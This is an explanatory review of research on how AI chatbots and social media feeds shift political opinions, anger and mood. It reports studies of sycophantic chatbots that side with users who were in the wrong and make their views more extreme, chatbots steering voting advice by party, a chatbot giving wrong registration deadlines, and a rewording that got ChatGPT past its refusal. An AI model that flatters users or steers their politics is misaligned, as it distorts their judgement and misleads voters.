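People may persuade themselves by writing the biased view, an explanation that Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes to the researchers. The suggestions had more influence than similar arguments presented as fixed text, which supports this explanation. But Particle.news reports that people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggestions, so writing the words can't be the whole explanation. A suggestion might also bring one side's arguments to mind as the writer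 decides what to say.

The experiments measured how much a biased assistant can influence people, but not how biased the assistants on the market are. A 2024 report by the Centre for Policy Studies, a London think tank, found a left-leaning bias in how 23 out of 24 AI systems answered questions about public policy, according to UNN. The slant that Williams-Ceci and colleagues built in was probably much stronger than any a typical user meets by accident, so an ordinary assistant is likely to have a smaller effect.

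### Whom chatbots tell people to vote for

Chatbots can also give different people different answers. Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT's memory, a feature that draws on a person's earlier conversations, and found that ChatGPT leaned slightly towards its users' own parties. They sent each election question four times from each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, they used the repeats to measure how much its answers varied when the memory setting stayed the same. Two other AI models rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

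Princeton CITP reports that, with memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. They were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The tone and the political leaning of the sources hardly changed. For Democratic users, however, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% when memory was turned on.

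Two examples from CITP Blog show that personalisation can add or remove a political slant. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received a neutral answer from ChatGPT with memory off, but a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with it on. A Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs received an answer that leaned Democratic with memory off and a neutral one with it on.

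Princeton CITP repeated the test with 167 users about a week after the vote, asking whom they *should have* voted for. ChatGPT named a candidate, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. It did so equally often with memory on and off. Its answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 SD, which chance could explain. Before the vote, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials, but none did afterwards. ChatGPT may have followed special rules during the campaign, or responded differently to a question in the past tense.

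Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic newspaper report, describes an experiment by Yale researchers in October 2026 with about 2,500 people in 35 states who used chatbots at least weekly. They talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok in their usual way, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When people asked for a recommendation without giving their own views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once they had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

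The two results differ mainly because the Yale participants could keep talking. The Princeton study used one fixed question, such as which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the cost of living mattered most, and recorded the reply. In a longer conversation, the chatbot can ask what else matters to the voter and match their answers to a candidate. The user can also rephrase a refused request. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options, it sent her to voter guides.

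The percentages also measure different things. Yale's 79% covers only conversations in which someone had asked for a recommendation and explained their views, whereas Princeton's 2 in 576 covers every answer to its voting-advice questions. Special rules during the campaign may explain some of the gap, but probably not much, because Princeton's figure rose only to 5.5% after the election.

A chatbot can recommend a candidate after a long conversation without changing the voter's mind. If a voter lists five priorities and the chatbot correctly names the candidate who shares them, it has helped the voter act on opinions they already held. The chatbot has more influence if it chooses which priorities to ask about. The Yale researchers pointed out that a chatbot's questions affect what people tell it, and therefore what it recommends.

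A test of nearly 500 races suggests that these choices could favour one party. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor, and his research studio told models to name one candidate in each race. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used an API, a connection meant for software developers, and that the ordinary ChatGPT app had declined the same request. Parikh replied that simple rewording got the app to answer. He also found that ChatGPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked more at immigration, taxes and crime. That choice of issues could tilt a comparison of candidates even if the chatbot never recommends one.

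Neither university showed that the answers changed anyone's vote. A chatbot can affect voting without changing an opinion, by getting a practical detail wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes research in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted that answer might have been unable to vote. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their testing through an API, though the researchers reported similar results from the web version.

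### How agreement makes people more certain

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how often 11 leading models side with their users. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

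The researchers then tested what this does to people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. Some read an AI reply that approved of the person's behaviour, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

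| Difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller for real quarrels, but not trivial. The increase in feeling right was equal to about 17 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the fall in willingness to make amends was equal to about 8. The sycophantic chatbot was realistic, because it approved of people's actions about as often as commercial models did. However, the researchers compared it with a chatbot designed not to flatter and had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may come from the other chatbot making people more willing to admit fault. They also measured only what people said they were willing to do, not whether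 they apologised.

The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these effects. Participants still rated those replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has a reason to leave the flattery in. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the version later published in *Science*, reports the same conclusions from three experiments with 2,405 participants.

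Sycophancy has a similar effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four models and four political topics. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots told to validate their users made people's views more extreme and more certain than unmodified chatbots did. Participants also rated themselves more highly for qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Chatbots told to disagree were less enjoyable to talk to, but they didn't make people's views less extreme. This may be because contradicting people does less to change their views than giving them many new facts.

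These chatbots had instructions to validate people, so an ordinary chatbot presumably has a weaker effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested an unmodified GPT model by having participants use it to work out the hidden rule behind some numbers. Over three rounds their confidence rose by 0.24 SD, but they came no closer to the answer. This figure compares the same people before and after, so some of the increase may come from spending longer on the puzzle.

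The paper's mathematics shows how agreement can mislead even a careful person. Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "each number is two more than the last". If the real rule is broader, perhaps only one random example in four would also fit the guess. Three fitting examples in a row would then look like strong evidence, and someone who thought they were random would multiply the odds on their guess by:

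4 × 4 × 4 = 64

But a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the guess. It would have found three whether the guess was right or wrong, so the odds shouldn't have changed. Every example may be accurate, and the error comes from not knowing how the chatbot selected them. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which a perfectly rational person puts forward bolder versions of an idea, receives agreement each time and spirals into delusion. This shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how often it happens.

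### Whether small nudges add up

AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on the history experiment, describes the effects as "modest" but suggests that they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment measured opinions after a single session, so it can't test this. Whether the effects build up depends on how quickly each one fades and how soon the next arrives. If each nudge has the same strength and fades at a steady rate, the total eventually levels off at:

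total shift = one nudge ÷ (1 − share that survives until the next nudge)

If a third of the 2.5-point shift from the history summaries lasted a month, as roughly a third of the effect on American voters did, one slanted answer a month would eventually produce a shift of just under 4 points, and one a week would produce about 10. One a day would produce about 70, which is hardly believable. Repeated answers must therefore lose some of their effect, probably because the tenth summary with the same slant contains little that is new to the reader.

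Most people probably don't get slanted answers on the same political subject very often. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October 2026, just before the midterms, and found that 0.51% were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has five conversations a day would discuss an election about once every 39 days. Counting questions about history or the news would raise the rate, and a few people will ask about politics constantly.

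In the laboratory, repeated exposure to a biased system can change people's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and over 300 rounds they became more biased themselves. But a snap judgement about ambiguous faces is probably much easier to change than an opinion on abortion.

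Kalla's experiment suggests that political opinions are harder to change, since eight weeks of covert argument barely moved them. An accidental slant should have even less effect. But the experiment's average result includes people who never raised the subject, so it is a poor guide to the effect on people who ask about it every week.

The effect on a whole population also depends on whether the nudges push people in the same direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports the concern that many people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's position on a policy. Rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, but a conversation with a single popular chatbot includes no rival source to counter its slant. But Grok and ChatGPT seem to lean in opposite directions, and a chatbot's slant may weaken when it agrees with a user who holds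 the other view. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) presents a method for measuring a model's default stance separately from its tendency to agree, which could help show which is stronger.

To find out whether nudges accumulate, researchers could randomly assign thousands of regular users to either an ordinary chatbot or a less slanted version for a year. They would ask for users' opinions every month and record which subjects they had discussed with the chatbot. If the effects accumulate, the gap between the two groups' opinions should keep growing for several months, especially on subjects that people often raise. If they don't, the gap should stop growing early or never appear. Comparing heavy users with light ones wouldn't work, because their opinions may have differed before they used a chatbot.

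Such a trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 SD, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for earlier opinions. A trial of sycophancy would also need to measure how certain people are and how far apart their views have moved. If liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative by the same amount, the average opinion wouldn't change.

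## Do recommender feeds make people angrier?

Recommender feeds can make people a little angrier while they read, but researchers haven't found that the anger lasts. In a 2024 experiment on X, hostile political posts raised readers' anger by about 5 points out of 100, as measured by a survey in the middle of their feed. When the same people looked back on the week in a later survey, there was no clear difference in anger.

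The popular claim about feeds and anger combines three questions: whether ranking software shows people more angry posts than they would otherwise see, whether those posts make readers angrier, and whether readers' political attitudes change. The answers can differ, since readers might, for example, scroll past furious posts without feeling anything.

### How engagement-based ranking works

Most large platforms rank posts by how likely they predict a user is to respond, which is called engagement-based ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, including whether the user would share it, reply or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long someone would watch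 a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

The details vary, but the basic method has four steps:

1. The software collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and, on many platforms, from accounts they don't.
2. For each candidate, it uses past behaviour to predict the chance that this user will take each action, such as liking or replying.
3. It multiplies each chance by a weight, which is a number the company chooses to reflect how much it values that action.
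4. It adds up the results to give each post a total score, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

Suppose post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a complaint about cyclists. The user is more likely to like the photo, but more likely to reply to the complaint.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as five likes | Score if a reply counts as one like |
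|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 |

The photo scores higher when likes and replies count equally, but the complaint scores higher once a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes, and much higher when a reply counts for five. A company can therefore greatly change what people see by changing one number.

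None of these steps measures anger, so the software favours angry posts only if anger leads people to take the actions that raise a post's score. A reply counts the same whether it is congratulations or an insult. An engineer who gave replies more weight to encourage conversation between friends could therefore end up promoting arguments between strangers.

### Facebook's extra weight for angry reactions

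Facebook once counted an angry emoji reaction as five likes when ranking posts. The weighting began in 2017 and also applied to the love, haha, wow and sad reactions, according to internal documents that Merrill and Oremus (2021) described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report. Facebook's theory was that posts with many reactions kept people on the site for longer.

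This meant a post could rank above a more popular one by making a few people angry. If 8% of users would click Like on a wedding photo and 2% would react angrily to a news story, the story would score 0.10 and the photo 0.08. The software also favored posts that it predicted would draw such reactions, so similar posts became more likely to appear (Nieman Lab, 2021).

Critics thought the Post's headline was misleading. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the extra weight applied to all five reactions, not just anger. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so the extra weight went to "love" about 26 times as often as to "angry".

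But these totals don't show what any one person saw. Someone who followed mostly relatives would have received more wedding photos, while someone who followed political pages might have received more posts that made people angry. People who ran pages and found anger easier to provoke than love also had a new reason to provoke it.

Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to a short blog post, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If that second-hand account is right, Facebook didn't need to reward angry reactions to keep people engaged. Angry posts could still do well if they drew comments and shares. The number of angry reactions also can't show how angry people felt or whether a different feed would have left them calmer.

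### Angrier tweets, and angrier readers

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, 806 American users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's software would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then read all of these tweets in random order and rated the emotions each author expressed and the emotions each tweet made them feel.

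The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the newest ones. They also expressed more sadness and anxiety, but those differences were about half as large. Because participants might have misjudged the tweet authors' emotions, the researchers also had GPT-4 rate the tweets, and its ratings showed the same pattern.

Readers felt angrier as well, although the difference was smaller than the one in the tweets themselves.

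| Difference between ranked and newest tweets (SD) | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier (0.12 SD), sadder (0.09 SD) and more anxious (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their ranking systems to see which ones bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier. Twitter's ranking seems to have picked tweets that increased all four emotions, especially anger.

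Politics accounted for much of the anger. Ranked political tweets expressed more hostility towards the other side, and people felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading them. Readers were also 0.18 SD less keen to see more tweets like these than more like the newest political tweets.

This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking showed people angrier posts. The evidence about readers' own anger is weaker, because participants stopped to rate every tweet, while people on Twitter can scroll past whatever doesn't interest them. Being asked how angry a tweet made them may also have led participants to report irritation they would otherwise have forgotten within seconds.

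### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured people's emotions while they used X normally, in an experiment with 1,256 Americans in the months before the 2024 presidential election. All the participants were Democrats or Republicans with at least some politics in their feeds. The 2024 version of the paper is titled *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

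Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. About one post in ten met this standard before they changed the feeds.

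After three days without changes, the researchers ran two parallel experiments for a week. In one, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the person's politics, which raised exposure to such posts by 23%. Short surveys sometimes appeared in the feed, and participants filled in a longer one afterward.

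| Effect, in points from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, during use | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, during use | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, during use | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |

On the anger scale, 0 meant "none at all" and 25 meant "a little", so the effect was about a fifth of the difference between no anger and a little anger. Sadness changed almost as much. Neither experiment affected how calm or excited people felt. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

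The 5-point effect mostly measures how people felt moments after reading a hostile post, and is probably larger than the effect on their average mood for the day, because of where the surveys appeared. In the experiment with extra hostile posts, the treatment group saw the survey soon after one of them, while the control group saw it at an equivalent point without the added post. In the other experiment, the control group could see a hostile post just before the survey, and the treatment group saw the survey where that post would have been.

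In the later survey, participants said how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media over the previous week. Neither experiment significantly affected their answers. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. The survey may also have been too crude to detect them, since it relied on memory and offered only five answers, from "never" to "all the time". Neither explanation supports the idea that a hostile feed leaves people angry for days.

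The shift in feelings about the other party did last until the later survey, the day after the experiment ended. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was comparable to three years of average historical change in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of its size, but the national trend has built up over decades, and the experiment did not measure whether the effect lasted beyond that day.

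Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect people who see them. Everyone in the study started with X's ranked feed, so they did not show how many of those posts were there because of the ranking. The effect of ranking on anger could be smaller than the effect of removing nearly all hostile posts, since a feed of the newest posts would still contain some.

More than a decade earlier, Facebook had tested for emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another. It hid some positive posts from some users and some negative posts from others, and Kramer, Guillory and Hancock counted the emotional words those users then wrote. In their study, published in 2014, people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

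The title of their paper mentioned "massive-scale emotional contagion". The experiment included a massive number of users, but the changes in their wording were tiny. Word counts are also a poor measure of feelings, because people may write more cheerfully to match their friends without feeling more cheerful. The experiment is better known for the public's anger that users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part. Hancock later worked with Piccardi on the X experiment, whose participants gave consent and directly reported how they felt.

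### Opinions that moved while hostility did not

Feeds can also change political opinions without making people dislike their opponents more. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,965 American X users in the summer of 2023. Users could then choose between a ranked feed and one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two for about seven weeks, so some had to switch and others kept the feed they already used.

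People who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But the switch had no detectable effect on their party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

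The change in opinion was about three and a half times as large as the effect of eight weeks of covert argument in Kalla's chatbot experiment, though the two studies involved different people and issues. A feed can show users political posts even if they never bring up politics, and about half the posts in participants' feeds were political.

Switching the other way, from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed, had no detectable effect on political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow. Participants who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the newest-first feed, so turning off the ranking doesn't undo its earlier effect.

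This explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the newest-first feed were older and more educated than those who kept the default, and may have differed in other ways. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but it couldn't rule out differences in personality. The change in opinion also seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, who were probably already more open to conservative posts.

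Hodler's university, St.Gallen, suggests that opinions on current issues can change within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer. That could explain why views on Ukraine changed but party loyalty didn't. The experiment's reported results don't include how angry people felt, so we don't know whether anger helped change their opinions. Many of the conservative posts could have persuaded people by drawing attention to crime or immigration, just as a chatbot's choice of issues can favour one party.

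### The 2020 election experiments

Before this experiment, the best-known research had found no political effects. During the 2020 presidential election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds with newest-first ones and reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

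People with the new feeds spent much less time on both platforms, and a larger share of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the amount of hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. The share from untrustworthy sources probably rose because Facebook's ranking software pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and a newest-first feed doesn't.

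Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on dislike of the other party. Facebook's ranking apparently showed people more uncivil posts without making them noticeably more hostile to their opponents.

Two related experiments reached similar conclusions. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. The science news service Scimex reports that this cut the political news people saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but didn't significantly affect polarization. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), researchers showed people about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. This didn't make them less polarized either.

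But even experiments this large could miss an effect of 0.02 or 0.03 SD, and later research suggests that effects of about that size are plausible.

### Six months of different rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, followed 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension showed some of them their usual feeds and others one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts or reliable news.

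Taken together, the alternatives reduced dislike of the other party by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one fell by 1.5 points out of 100. Part of that drop came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other.

This was one of ten outcomes Stray and colleagues had planned to test, and with that many tests a small effect can easily appear by chance. But all five alternatives moved people in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effect is also similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

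In the experiment, an alternative feed that promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts did not significantly reduce dislike of the other party. Another feed that promoted the same kinds of posts but also demoted insults, threats and moral outrage reduced it by 0.042 SD. This suggests that it helps to demote outrage as well as promote constructive posts, but the difference between the two feeds was too small to be sure.

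Adding news from reliable sources reduced dislike of the other party by 0.044 SD, but it also lowered people's ratings of their experiences on the platforms by 0.068 SD. Bad news may be unpleasant to read even when it makes people less hostile, so a feed that upsets people isn't necessarily dividing them.

### Why the experiments disagree

The main feed experiments differ in so many ways that some disagreement is unsurprising.

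| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Length | Anger | Dislike of the other party | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked or newest tweets | One survey | Higher after ranked tweets | Higher after ranked tweets | Not reported |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of hostile posts | One week | Changed during use, but not in the later survey | Changed by 2 to 2.5 points | Not reported |
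| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on or off | Seven weeks | Not reported | No detectable change | More conservative when switched on |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off | Up to three months | Not reported | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Six months | Not reported | Slightly lower | Not reported |

The most important difference is probably what the researchers changed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts and left most of the feed alone. Switching off the ranking changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel each other out. On Facebook, people saw less hateful content but more politics. On X, posts from news organisations made up 27% of the newest-first feed, compared with 11% of the ranked one, and the newest-first feed had fewer posts from political activists and entertainers.

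What a study measures matters almost as much. Anger can rise and fall within minutes, so an experiment that asks about it weeks later will probably miss it. Dislike of the other party is more stable, and people may have held it for decades. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about their opponents immediately after each tweet. That is more likely to detect a change than a general question at the end of a three-month study.

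The platforms also differ. X attracts people who want to read about politics, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed contained less than 5% political posts. Making political posts less hostile would do little for someone who uses Facebook mainly to see family photos. Ranking can also change over time and under new owners, so results from Twitter in early 2023 may not apply to X today.

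Longer experiments have not found larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues found a change in dislike of the other party after one week, while Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Stray and colleagues found an effect after six months, but it was, if anything, slightly smaller than the one-week effect.

How much of the altered feed people saw may explain this better than how long the studies lasted. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a web browser, where the extension could control what they saw. Stray and colleagues couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. Someone who read a calmer feed on a laptop for 15 minutes and the usual feed on a phone for an hour would have received only a weak version of the treatment, even over six months.

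The 2020 experiment switched ranking off for people who had used it for years. If ranking had already influenced whom they followed and what they believed, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, a few weeks without it would not reverse that. The 2020 results therefore show that turning ranking off doesn't quickly make people less polarized, but they can't rule out an earlier effect.

### Would people be as angry without an algorithm?

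People might produce and seek out just as much outrage without recommender feeds. Many studies have found that emotional posts get more engagement, but Milli and colleagues point out that this could reflect whom users choose to follow. They give YouTube as an example. Many people believed its recommendations led viewers to extreme videos, but later research found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites.

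Some evidence from Twitter supports this objection. Milli and colleagues used participants' ratings to build a hypothetical feed of the tweets those participants most wanted to see. It was less angry than Twitter's ranked feed. It also had fewer hostile tweets, mainly because it left out tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same, so people seem to dislike hostility mostly when it targets their own side.

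The evidence is also mixed on whether hostile political posts get more engagement than other political posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement-based ranking would promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. However, Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement. The results may differ because toxic content includes non-political posts, such as insults about football.

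The best reply to the objection is that people's choices can't explain everything Milli and colleagues found. The ranked feed was much angrier than the newest-first feed, which came from the accounts each person had chosen to follow. People may also reply to infuriating tweets they wish they hadn't seen. They valued the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the newest-first feed, so Twitter wasn't simply giving them the political tweets they wanted.

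Gauthier and colleagues showed that a ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts then also appear in their newest-first feed. If some of those accounts post angry content, comparing the two feeds will underestimate how much anger the ranking has added.

Ranking could also affect what people write. If politicians and journalists learn that outrage reaches more readers, they may write more of it, and it will then appear in every kind of feed. The experiments can't measure this, because each one changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for all users would have a larger effect, but they have not tested it.

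Removing a feed's ranking would not remove the reward for outrage, because people can still like angry posts in a newest-first feed and share them with their followers.

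## Do recommender feeds make people depressed?

Using Facebook or Instagram seems to lower people's mood slightly on average, but researchers haven't shown how much of this effect comes from how the feeds rank posts. Most studies of social media and low mood compare people who use a platform with people who use it less or not at all. Someone who leaves Instagram stops seeing posts ranked by its feed, but they also stop seeing their friends' photos and the likes on their own posts, and they no longer spend time scrolling there.

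To measure the effect of ranking alone, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only which posts they see. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X. They found that hostile posts made people slightly sadder while they were reading, with no clear difference in how they remembered feeling over the week.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The largest experiment on leaving social media was part of the same collaboration with Meta that tested newest-first feeds in 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay off for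 only the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about leaving, and they differed only in the payment and the other five weeks.

Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, from "never" to "all of the time". The table shows how much better the people who stayed away felt.

| Improvement (SD) | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
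|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| All three combined | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The combined improvement is larger than the average of the three because combining answers cancels out some of their random variation, which makes the standard deviation smaller.

Chance could explain both anxiety results and the result for depression on Instagram. The combined Instagram result is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the 61 planned outcomes. The Facebook result is much more certain.

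These effects are small, equivalent on average to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues calculated that leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve well-being by 0.27 SD.

The result may not apply to everyone, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and it ran in the weeks before an election, which are unusually stressful. The effect wasn't significantly larger among people who were more involved in politics, so the researchers found no sign that the election explained it. Participants knew whether they had left, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

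About a quarter of participants let software track their phones, which showed what they did with the time they saved. Leaving Facebook cut people's use of it by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 minutes less on it and made up all of that time on other apps. Some of the time went to TikTok and YouTube, which also have recommender feeds. If those feeds lower people's mood just as much, someone who swaps Instagram for TikTok will feel no better, and Instagram will look harmless. So the experiment compared using Facebook or Instagram with whatever people did instead, not with life without recommender feeds.

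### Facebook before it had a feed

An older study suggests that a social network can lower people's mood without ranking anything. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time in 2004 and 2005. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared those opening dates with the results of a long-running survey of students' health.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time between groups. Suppose students' average distress rises from 40 to 43 at a college that gets Facebook, and from 40 to 41 at a college still waiting for it. If distress at the first college would also have risen by 1 point without Facebook, then Facebook added 2. That assumption is more likely to hold when the company decides which colleges get the service first than when students decide for themselves when to join.

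Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. Allcott and colleagues put the effect at 0.085 standard deviations. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had affected their studies.

The US Surgeon General cited this work in an advisory about social media and young people. But a post on a statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), points out that Facebook in those years had no content feed or general photo sharing. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effects of Instagram or TikTok today, but it helps separate the effects of a platform from those of its ranking. Early Facebook had no ranked feed, yet it seems to have lowered students' mood at least as much as leaving Facebook improved people's mood in 2020. Ranking can't have caused the earlier effect, though it may still contribute to the later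 one.

### Why smaller trials find larger effects

Smaller experiments have found much larger benefits from cutting down on social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. Cutting down reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41), after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. That is about six times the effect on depression of leaving Facebook before the 2020 election.

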